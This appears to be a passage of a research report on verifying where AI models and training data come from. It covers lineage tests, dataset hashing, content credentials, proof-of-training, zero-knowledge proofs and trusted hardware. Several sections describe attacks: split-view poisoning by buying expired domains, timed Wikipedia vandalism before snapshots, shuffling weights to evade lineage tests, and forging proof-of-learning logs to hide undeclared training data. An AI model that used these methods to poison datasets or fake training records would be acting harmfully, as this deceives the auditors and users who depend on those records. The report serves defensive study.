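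If the weights are available, an investigator can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this using the order of a network's hidden units, the small computing elements in its inner layers. This order is arbitrary, so two models that started from different random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. It then calculates the exact probability that two independent models would match at least as well by chance.

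The method identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

An evader can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which does not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version that first realigns the units. It does not give exact probabilities, but in their tests it separated related from unrelated models, even after the team had retrained whole layers from scratch. Neither version shows which model is the parent, and two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor also count as related.

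Quantized files are harder for some methods to handle. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) listed support for them as future work. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, converts samples of a quantized file back to ordinary numbers before comparing them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it gave a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model and takes about two minutes.

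The method can also estimate the proportions of a merge. If two parents have the weights 0.30 and 0.40 at some position and the merged model has 0.34, the merge apparently used 60 percent of the first parent and 40 percent of the second. Bin Adil and Aamir fit the proportions to about 500,000 sampled weights, and for one merge with a published recipe they came within 0.011 of the true values. The method works only if the candidates include the actual parents or their fingerprints.

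The main test compared 15 models with eight possible parents. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 true pairs and reported no match in the 107 false ones. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the pairs were independent, finding no errors in 107 would be compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 3 percent.

### Further training and distillation

Researchers disagree about how well these signals survive further training. Zhu and colleagues' result with Llemma suggests that they can last a very long time. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a true descendant and an unrelated model were trained on the same new text. Existing methods largely tracked the similarity of the text rather than the shared origin. The paper proposes a different fingerprint, which identified the descendant correctly, and also tests models fine-tuned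 from Llama 2 on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also reports that existing weight-based methods fail to tell models apart in many cases. High recall on ordinary fine-tuned models may therefore not carry over to models with heavy further training.

Signals in a model's answers also fade from one generation to the next. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, found that models resemble their parents more than their grandparents, but they could still usually tell grandparents from unrelated models. Their benchmark of 455 models relies on publishers to declare each model's parents, so a false declaration would count as a true relationship.

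Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, is also hard to trace because it copies none of the existing model's weights. Zhu and colleagues define the two models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that their tool cannot detect the connection. Tests based on answers might detect it. LeafBench, a collection of 149 models used in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), includes distilled models as well as fine-tuned and merged ones.

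### Searching among 10,000 models

Suppose someone discovers a backdoor in a popular model, and an investigator wants to find the model's descendants among 10,000 candidates, 20 of which are true descendants. The investigator's test has 95 percent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it finds 19 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,980, or about 100 models. Only 19 of the about 119 matches, or 16 percent, are correct.

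On a benchmark with 100 related and 100 unrelated pairs, the same test would produce 95 true matches and one false one, a precision of 99 percent. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but its precision is lower among the 10,000 candidates because descendants are much rarer there.

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02 percent for 90 percent of the matches in the larger search to be correct. Researchers would need to run a test on roughly 14,000 unrelated pairs without a single error to show convincingly that it is that accurate. The investigator could instead apply a second test to the 119 matches. This would remove most of the false ones if the two tests made unrelated errors, but models trained on similar data might cause false matches in both.

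A similar problem arises when an investigator compares one model with many possible parents. If the false-positive rate is 1 percent and errors are independent, comparing a model with 50 unrelated models would produce at least one false match about 40 percent of the time. Qiu and colleagues reduce this problem by judging the candidates together. Their method tests whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest, sets it aside if it does, and repeats the test until no candidate stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96 percent of trials and returned 2.1 models on average. It used about 100,000 prompts per model, compared with 3,000 in Nikolić and colleagues' main results.

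### Lineage tests in a coverage metric

A lineage test is more informative when a publisher has already named a parent. Suppose 2,000 models have a declared parent and 1,900 of the declarations are true. If the test has the same error rates as before, it gives these results:

| Declaration | Test agrees | Test disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| True (1,900) | 1,805 | 95 |
| False (100) | 1 | 99 |

When a lineage test supports a model's declared parent, the declaration is almost always correct, so an analyst could reasonably report the share of models that pass. The false-positive rate may be higher in practice, because a false declaration could name a close relative of the true parent. Nearly half of the declarations that the test contradicts come from honest publishers, so a contradiction justifies further investigation but is not enough to accuse a publisher of lying.

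An analyst should count these models separately from those with a valid signature or a reproduced conversion, because a lineage test can support a claim about ancestry but cannot show that a file is unaltered. A change to one row of weights, like the one that affected "hot", would barely lower a similarity of 0.998. For the same reason, a fine-tuned model with a new backdoor could still match its parent.

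Estimating the number of undeclared descendants from the number of matches is also risky. In the search of 10,000 models, an analyst who knew both error rates could subtract the expected false matches and estimate that there were about 20 descendants. If the analyst assumed a false-positive rate of 1 percent but the true rate were 1.2 percent, the same calculation would give about 41.

The denominator of a coverage figure should include models without a clear result. modelDNA gives no firm answer when its estimated probability of a relationship is between 50 and 90 percent, and its reference database covers only 37 base models. Leaving out the uncertain cases and the models whose parents are outside the database would raise the coverage figure even though no more models had been traced.

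## Can the origin of a training corpus be confirmed?

A model usually has one publisher, but a training corpus can contain documents from millions of websites. The origin of a corpus can mean the origin of the dataset file, of each document in it, or of each document's content.

Suppose a company publishes a dataset of recipes. The file comes from the company, but one document in it comes from a cooking blog, where the company's crawler (a program that downloads web pages) found it on 3 May. The blogger had copied the document's content from an old cookbook without saying so.

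The company can sign the dataset much as it would sign a model. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes extending OpenSSF's model-signing method so that a single manifest also covers datasets and related files. The signature on the recipe dataset would still be valid if the company had invented the blog's address, or if an intruder had rewritten the recipe on 2 May, so it confirms the origin of the file but not of the documents or their content.

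An analyst who measures coverage has to choose which level of evidence counts as confirmation. If a company signs a file of 1,000 recipes, keeps a dated copy of the source page for 600 of them, and has a signed statement from the author for 20, the share with a confirmed origin is 100, 60 or 2 percent, depending on the level chosen.

### Datasets made of links

Document origins are especially uncertain in datasets that consist of links. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. The images take up several hundred terabytes, and compilers of such datasets often avoid distributing copies for privacy or copyright reasons. Users therefore have to download the images from the original websites.

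In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they call split-view poisoning, in which a dataset's compiler and a later user see different content at the same address. The attacker buys an expired domain name and serves a new image at every listed address on that domain. The captions stay the same because they are part of the published list.

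The researchers examined ten datasets released between 2010 and 2022. They looked for domains that no longer existed and that a registrar offered for sale, and calculated how many of the listed images an attacker could control for $1,000. These are the results for seven of the ten:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
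| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 percent of any of the ten datasets for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, and the researchers needed only 1,000 to manipulate a model in their trial.

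Older datasets usually have more expired domains, but even a new one can have some. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that someone could already control 0.1 percent of its images by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains. These domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile the dataset.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of the listed images on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads. They answered every image request with an error message, so they did not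 poison any data.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, one domain had changed hands and now served different images, but it belonged to a domain reseller who showed advertisements. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M. That search was weaker because nobody had saved the original images, so they had to compare numerical summaries instead. They also inspected only a few thousand of the domains with changes.

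### Stored hashes

The compiler of a list of images can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image along with its address. The user's software then discards any downloaded image whose hash doesn't match the published one.

However, the software discards images that changed for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their 2018 hashes. A user who required matching hashes would have lost two thirds of the dataset. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images, for example during a redesign.

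Perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, would preserve more of the data. COYO-700M includes them. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so these hashes offer little protection against attacks.

Carlini and colleagues notified each dataset's maintainers. Six datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M and its larger successor, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. A later version of the paper lists three datasets released after the first version (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC), none of which included hashes.

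Publishing hashes does not ensure that anyone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study but no official download program. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes, and for PubFig the user had to run a separate script to do so. A count of datasets with published hashes would include both, even though most of the popular scripts ignored the hashes.

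The date of the hashes matters too. By August 2022, nine months after LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its images differed at least slightly from the originals. If someone computed hashes from a download made that month, a match would confirm the August version of those images, not the version the compilers had listed.

### Snapshots of changing websites

A compiler can avoid split-view poisoning by distributing copies of the documents. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a full snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and developers train on the snapshots. An attacker can still vandalize an article just before the snapshot program copies it. Moderators may undo the edit minutes later, but it remains in the snapshot.

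An attacker has to time a malicious edit so that the article is copied before anyone corrects it. Carlini and colleagues found that the program copied Wikipedia articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so they could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. From 18 months of past edits, they estimated that about 32 percent of corrections came more than an hour after the vandalism. From these results, they calculated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. The median across 35 other languages was 8.2 percent. A real attacker would probably achieve much less, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals.

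The researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that moderators on the English Wikipedia would correct 50 percent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

A hash of the snapshot cannot reveal this attack, because the vandalized article came from Wikipedia and every later user will receive it unchanged.

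### Checking one document with a hash tree

Whoever compiles a corpus can publish a single hash of it, but checking one document against that hash requires all the others. A Merkle tree, which Sentry uses for weights, removes that requirement. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that developers build such a tree for every training corpus and sign its top value, called the root. The proposal is a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026, not an adopted standard.

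With eight documents, D1 to D8, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the documents | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |
| Hashes of pairs | H12 (from H1 and H2), H34, H56, H78 |
| Hashes of pairs of pairs | H1234 (from H12 and H34), H5678 |
| Root | R (from H1234 and H5678) |

Suppose an auditor has document D3 and the signed root R, and wants to confirm that D3 was in the corpus. The developer supplies H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor hashes D3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678. If the final value equals R, D3 was one of the eight documents. If anyone had changed a word of D3, H3 would be different, and so would every value computed from it. The auditor does not need to see the other seven documents.

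Doubling the corpus adds only one value to those the developer supplies. For a corpus of 15 million documents, the size in Sharif's example, the developer supplies 24 values, or 768 bytes in total.

To check a hash, the auditor needs exactly the bytes that the developer hashed. A newspaper checking whether a corpus contains its article has the web page, but the corpus may contain only the text, without menus and advertisements. The developer would therefore have to hand over the cleaned version, which the newspaper could then compare with the web page by reading both.

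Proving that a document is absent is harder. The eight-document tree provides no short proof that a ninth document is missing. If the developer sorts the documents by hash, they can show the two adjacent documents that the missing one would fall between. This proves only that the exact version is missing, and the corpus could still contain a copy that differs by one character.

### What the tree cannot show about earlier events

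A signed root, like a signature on a model, can reveal only changes made after signing. If the crawler fetched D3 on 3 May, an employee altered it on 10 May, and the developer signed the root on 20 May, the altered version would pass the auditor's check. The check also cannot show that D3 came from the address in the developer's records, or that the website served that content on 3 May.

Sharif's format can include statements about the corpus alongside its hash. In the draft's example, the developer declares that every document is licensed and that a screening for poisoned documents flagged none. An outsider would need the documents and evidence about their licenses to verify these statements.

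Developers could shorten the unprotected period by hashing each page as soon as the crawler receives it and publishing a signed root every day. An independent crawler could fetch the same pages at about the same time and sign its own hashes. Matching hashes would be good evidence of what the website served, but many pages change with every visit because of advertisements or dates.

Large web archives such as Common Crawl have no trusted original. For these, Carlini and colleagues also mention that a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. They leave the details to future work. They recommend a public log of dataset lists and hashes, like the logs for website certificates, so that a compromised maintainer could not secretly give different users different versions.

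None of these measures work on pages that a developer collected years ago. A tree built today shows only what the developer has now. Many developers may not even have the original data, because storing full copies is often impractical or legally risky, according to *Datasig* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits. The company's tool keeps a fingerprint of the dataset so that others can trace and verify the training data later. A fingerprint can help someone recognize a dataset they already have, but nobody can use it to recover lost documents or find out who wrote them.

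### Signed content

Evidence about the origin of content has to come from someone who was present when it was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed Content Credentials to provide this evidence. A camera or an editing program attaches a manifest to the file, which contains a hash of the content, statements about how the file was produced, and a digital signature.

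C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. A trusted time-stamp lets people check the signature even after the signer's certificate has expired. As with other attestations, the signature does not make the signed statements true; for example, a camera would also sign a photograph of a computer screen.

The credentials can record later edits. In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a photojournalist takes a picture with a camera that supports the system, and a newspaper editor crops it. The editing program writes a new manifest that lists the crop and names the original photo as the parent. A reader who trusts both signers can trace the picture back to the camera.

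C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written for an earlier version of the specification, suggests giving a training dataset one credential that lists every file as an ingredient. The compiler vouches for the collection through this credential, and images can also have their own credentials from the photographers or their cameras. Text is more difficult because, according to the guidance, existing text datasets cannot hold an embedded manifest, so the compiler has to store the manifest in a separate file.

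Signatures could provide evidence at all three levels of origin, but only for content whose creators signed it. A photographer could sign an old picture now, but the signature would show only that the photographer claims it today.

A credential also may not show whether the creator allows training. C2PA (2026) clarified in January that its specification contains no standard statement about text and data mining, although other groups may add one. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a separate group's statements about training and data mining have replaced C2PA's earlier ones.

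### Provenance records for whole datasets

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, instead designed a standard form for describing datasets. In March 2025, OASIS (2025), an international standards organization, announced that a new committee would develop the form further. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft to public review until June 2026.

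The alliance's form covers the dataset's source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, date, type, method of creation and intended use, according to the trade publication CMSWire. The source is the person, organization, system or device the dataset came from, and the lineage points to the records of the datasets that went into it. The form also names an issuer, who may not be the source, as CDP Institute explains. The recipe company would be the issuer of its dataset and could enter cooking blogs as the source.

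The issuer vouches for all of these entries. A buyer who finds a problem knows whom to ask, but the form contains no evidence that the entries are correct. IBM, which helped write the standards, tested them in its own process for approving datasets to see whether they would speed up access to trustworthy data. Faster access would not show whether the records were accurate.

The form is also too coarse to trace single documents. The alliance's proposed standards applied to a dataset as a whole, according to CMS Critic, another trade publication. The new OASIS committee plans to support labels for tables and columns as well, but a text corpus often holds all its documents in a single column, so that column's label would describe millions of websites.

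### Copying, filtering and translation

Developers rarely train on documents exactly as they found them. Each processing step affects the evidence differently:

| Step | Hash of a document | Content credential | Dataset record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Still matches | Remains if embedded; a separate file can get lost | Remains valid if the copier passes it on |
| Filtering | Matches for the documents that are left | Remains with those documents | Compiler needs a new record that names the old dataset |
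| Deduplication | Matches for the copy that is left | Remains only if that copy had one | Same as for filtering |
| Translation | No longer matches | No longer matches; the translator can sign a new one that names the original | Same as for filtering, with translation as the method |

Filtering changes the corpus's root, so the compiler has to build a new hash tree. The compiler can still use the old tree to prove that each remaining document was in the original corpus, but the old tree cannot show that the filter removed the right documents. To check that, someone with access to the original corpus would have to run the same filter again and compare the roots.

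Deduplication can discard the best evidence of origin. Suppose 40 websites carry the same news agency story, and only the agency's own page has a signed credential. If deduplication keeps a copy from one of the other 39 sites, the corpus compiler's records will correctly name the site where the crawler found that copy, but the agency's signature will be lost. Compilers can avoid this by saving the addresses of all 40 copies, and any credentials attached to them, before deleting the duplicates.

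A hash cannot confirm that one text is a translation of another, because the two texts have different bytes. The translator can sign a statement that contains the hashes of both texts, but a user who doubts the translation has to compare their meanings or translate the original again. If a model translated the text, that model is also part of the translation's origin.

### Machine-generated data

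Developers also train models on text and images that other models generated. The origin of each such item includes the model that generated it, the prompt, any material supplied with the prompt, and that model's training data.

Content Credentials can record some of the origin of images in a training corpus. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes a statement that discloses the use of AI, and explains how to list the prompts and reference files as ingredients. Someone compiling a corpus can use these records to separate images labeled as machine-generated from those labeled as photographs. The ingredients describe what went into a single image, so evidence about the training corpus of the model that generated it has to come from elsewhere.

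Sharif's draft proposes a service that would sign a record each time a model answers a request. The record would contain hashes of the prompt, the answer and the model's weights. Other signed records would link the weights to the root of the corpus that the developer names as their training data. Someone who used the service to generate a dataset of a million math exercises could keep the signed records with it, and others could trace each exercise back to that root. According to Sharif, no production system signed individual answers in this way as of March 2026.

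The signature would cover the exact answer, so it would no longer match if the compiler corrected a mistake in an exercise or removed an introductory sentence. It also would not show who wrote the content. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, the service will sign the poem as the model's output. Sharif notes that anyone with access to such a service can obtain signed outputs for inputs of their choice.

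Coverage metrics are difficult to apply to machine-generated documents. Suppose a developer knows the origin of 95 percent of a model's training corpus, and the model then writes 100,000 documents. It would be wrong to report that 95,000 of them have a known origin, because all 100,000 came from the same weights, shaped by the whole corpus. An analyst could report that 100 percent of the documents are labeled with the model that wrote them, and give the 95 percent separately for that model's corpus. If the corpus contains text from an older model, the analyst needs the same figures for that model, and will have to stop at the first model whose developer has not disclosed them.

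Much machine-generated text may have no label. A cooking blogger could publish a recipe written by a chatbot, and a crawler would still record the blog's address correctly. A missing credential does not help identify such text, because most people who write their own recipes do not attach credentials either. If a compiler's records correctly label 5 percent of a corpus as machine-generated, the true share is at least 5 percent.

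## Can weights be tied to the data they were trained on?

Suppose a company publishes a medical model and claims to have trained it only on a million licensed articles. The company has signed the weights and published the root of a hash tree of the articles. A hospital that wants to use the model still needs evidence that the published weights were produced from these articles, this training code and these starting weights, and nothing else.

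The hashes do not prove that the company trained the model only on the articles. If it also used stolen patient records, it could still publish correct hashes of the articles and the weights. The hospital could check both hashes, but it could not tell from them which data the weights were trained on. It could repeat the training and compare the results, but that would cost about as much as the original run.

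A longer record has the same weakness if nobody checks the calculations. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that links a list of training documents to the trained weights. An auditor confirms that the list matches its hash, the chain of entries is intact, the first and last weights are the expected ones, and the recorded results agree with the entries. The auditor does not repeat any of the training, so the company could leave the patient records out of the ledger. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, warns that an intact hash chain does not show that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

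The company could also sign statements about its data, code and settings, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes, but the hospital would still depend on the company's honesty. Spoczynski and Melara observe that current approaches lack an efficient way to tie attestations about training data to the resulting models. Establishing that link requires evidence about the training calculations.

### Re-running parts of the training

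A training program usually starts from random weights and works through the corpus in batches. After each batch, it calculates how the model's error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If this rate of change (the gradient) is 0.2 for a weight of 0.500, and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.500 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.498. A large run makes many thousands of these updates. Anyone who has the weights before an update, the batch and the settings can repeat the update and compare the result with the original.

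*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a verification method. The developer saves checkpoints during training and logs which data went into each update. A trusted verifier then re-runs some segments between checkpoints. To save computation, the original scheme prioritized the segments in which the weights changed most. The log passes if each re-run ends within a set distance of the saved checkpoint, a condition that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states formally.

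Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check work done by untrusted computers. A thief who copied the final weights would not have the log, and they argued that forging one by working backwards would take at least as much computation as training. They considered only forgers who wanted to spend less than the real developer. But the medical company has already paid for the training, and might pay as much again to hide the patient records.

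Several papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), then reported ways to forge a log that passes verification. Some forgeries depend on the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data. A forger can pick supposedly random starting weights that are close to the final ones, or construct training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Other forgeries exploit the differences in weights that the verifier has to tolerate because honest re-runs do not match exactly.

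In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data. The verifier should accept an honest account of the data with high probability and reject a false one, even from a forger who spends more computation than the training took. In their protocol, the developer hashes the corpus and uses the hash to generate both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Any change to the corpus changes both, so a forger cannot choose them to fit a false account. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as unproven heuristics that others should try to break. The defense also needs the data in advance, so it does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains.

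The tolerance is necessary because different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. During training, such differences accumulate until two honest runs have clearly different weights.

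Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed these differences in their tests. The developer calculates at higher precision than necessary and rounds after each layer. This usually gives the same value on every processor, but a result close to a rounding boundary might round up on one and down on another. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded the close cases, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

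When an honest re-run reproduces the weights exactly, the two sides can compare hashes instead of distances. The auditor repeats the whole training run. If the final hashes differ, the auditor and developer compare a checkpoint halfway through, then keep halving the remaining range until they find the first disagreement. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then re-run the segment of training that leads to that checkpoint to see who is right. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

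The client has to trust at least one auditor, and the developer has to show the auditor the data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes re-running selected segments of training to check whether large developers follow rules, but says that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data and weights.

### How many segments to re-run

Repeating a whole training run takes a lot of compute, so a verifier may re-run a random sample of segments. The developer has to commit to all the checkpoints, for example by publishing their hashes, before the verifier draws the sample. Otherwise, the developer could prepare genuine records for the chosen segments only. *SciCheck* (2026) includes such a commitment for each pass through the data.

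Suppose the medical company's log has 1,000 segments, and the company secretly used patient records in 20 of them. A verifier re-runs 50 segments drawn at random. The first is accurate with probability 980/1,000. If it is, the next is accurate with probability 979/999, and so on. Multiplying the 50 fractions gives the chance that the verifier finds no false segments, about 35.5 percent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 64.5 percent. If only one segment in the log is false, the chance of finding it is 50/1,000, or 5 percent.

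| Segments re-run | Chance of finding at least one of 20 false segments | Chance of finding a single false segment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.5% | 5% |
| 138 | 95% | 13.8% |
| 950 | nearly 100% | 95% |

These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment. A verifier who tolerates small differences between processors, as *OVIG* (2026) does, may miss some false segments. Shorter segments mean less computation per re-run, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. For a 140 GB model, 1,000 checkpoints take up 140 TB, not counting the other values needed to resume training.

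The verifier can sometimes do better by looking for unusual segments. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 in 18 segments and added undeclared data to one of them, either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more from code repositories. The weights changed noticeably more in that segment, and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy. A developer might hide the larger change by leaving out as much declared data as they add, or by temporarily lowering the learning rate. *ReplayAudit* (2026) combines this approach with random sampling by first sorting the segments into groups using measurements from each training step.

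### Checking while the model trains

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the re-runs into training. A checking program records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after every update. It also repeats a random 1 percent of updates while the weights it needs are still in memory. This produces a signed certificate that others can check without repeating the training.

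Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. They trained the largest on two graphics processors, and each update took at most 19% longer than usual, while the run needed at most 11% more memory. They describe this as the first demonstration with practical overheads for language models of that size. The program could do some of its work while the processors were waiting for each other.

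In the tests, the program detected harmful amounts of added, removed or substituted data almost every time. Liu and Sharma had spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to find. If the company used patient records in 300 updates, and the program has a 1 percent chance of repeating each update, it has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If all the records went into one update, the program would have only a 1 percent chance of catching it. A single update can hold a lot of text. Each one in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used 491,520 tokens, enough for nearly 500 documents of 1,000 tokens.

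The checking program runs on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma obscure its code and assume that the developer cannot alter it or imitate its signatures. A hospital that doubts this assumption would have little reason to trust the certificate. In principle, a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly could replace the assumption, but Liu and Sharma chose obscured code because it is faster.

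### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement to others without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the developer first publishes commitments to the corpus and the weights, which, like hashes, fix the contents without disclosing them. Software then turns the training calculations into equations, and the developer proves that the private numbers satisfy all of them. For the weight in the earlier example, one equation would be "new weight = old weight − 0.01 × gradient", and many others would define how the gradient is calculated from the batch. The verifier needs to trust the mathematics and the translation into equations, but not the developer or an auditor.

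The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that adds an audit stage after the developer has proved that the committed corpus produced the weights. Auditors can ask questions about the corpus or the weights, and the developer has to prove each answer. The hospital could ask whether the corpus contains a particular patient's record without seeing the rest of the corpus.

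Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early systems covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended proofs to networks with millions of weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that a later system, Kaizen, needed 22 minutes to prove one update of an image network with 10 million weights, though another paper puts it at about 15 minutes. At 22 minutes for each batch of 16 images, proving a single pass through the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, would take about 48 days. The re-running method of Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds per update for the same task, which comes to about five hours for the pass.

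Researchers have since applied such proofs to the fine-tuning of language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a proof that should fail if the developer swaps in an unapproved document, skips an update or changes the settings. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It claims to handle models with billions of weights. These proofs could show which documents the developer used for fine-tuning, but not what data went into the base model.

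Some recent speed records are for proving a different claim. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls its system a proof of training, but the system proves how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training took. The hospital could learn from this proof that the model predicts medical text well, but not whether the company trained it on patient records.

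Liang and colleagues say that proving every update of a large language model in the straightforward way is impractical with current techniques. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in their June 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Proving the largest training runs would still be a big step from the fine-tuning proofs of 2025.

### Attested training hardware

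Trusted execution environments can provide evidence about a whole training run with much less overhead, if users trust the hardware. The processor hashes the training program before starting it and isolates it from other software on the machine. The program hashes the corpus and the starting weights, trains the model and hashes the result. The hardware then helps to sign a statement containing all these hashes. A user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of code they have inspected.

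*Atlas* tested this approach on Intel processors by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. For the ranking model, it used two base models with about 2 billion weights each. In preliminary tests, the approach increased training time by less than 8 percent. The paper also cites earlier work that fine-tuned Llama 2 in trusted execution environments with an overhead below 10 percent.

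The design relies on correctly built hardware and does not protect against physical attacks, or against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. This gap is serious when the developer owns the machines, because the medical company could open its own servers in private without having to get into the building first, as an outside attacker would. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor could undermine the whole scheme.

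*Atlas* also left attestation by graphics processors and training across several machines for later work, and developers of large models need both. Trusted hardware can also do only part of the checking. *ReplayAudit* lists a 2026 system, AFTUNE, that combines trusted hardware with sampled re-runs.

Even a genuine attestation covers only what the program measured. If the approved program could also read files over the network, the company could feed it patient records that do not appear in the statement. The user therefore has to confirm that the program cannot read any input without hashing it.

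### Signs that a model has seen a document

Researchers use statistical tests to look for traces that training data left in the weights. A model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is usually slightly lower on text from its training corpus than on similar new text. Choi and colleagues define memorization of a document as the model's average loss on unseen documents minus its loss on that document. If these losses are 3.2 and 2.9, memorization is 0.3.

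That figure alone is weak evidence, because the document might be easy to predict. Choi and colleagues therefore compare successive checkpoints. In their tests, memorization of a document rose most at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then slowly faded. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and in models of up to 1 billion weights from Pythia, a family whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

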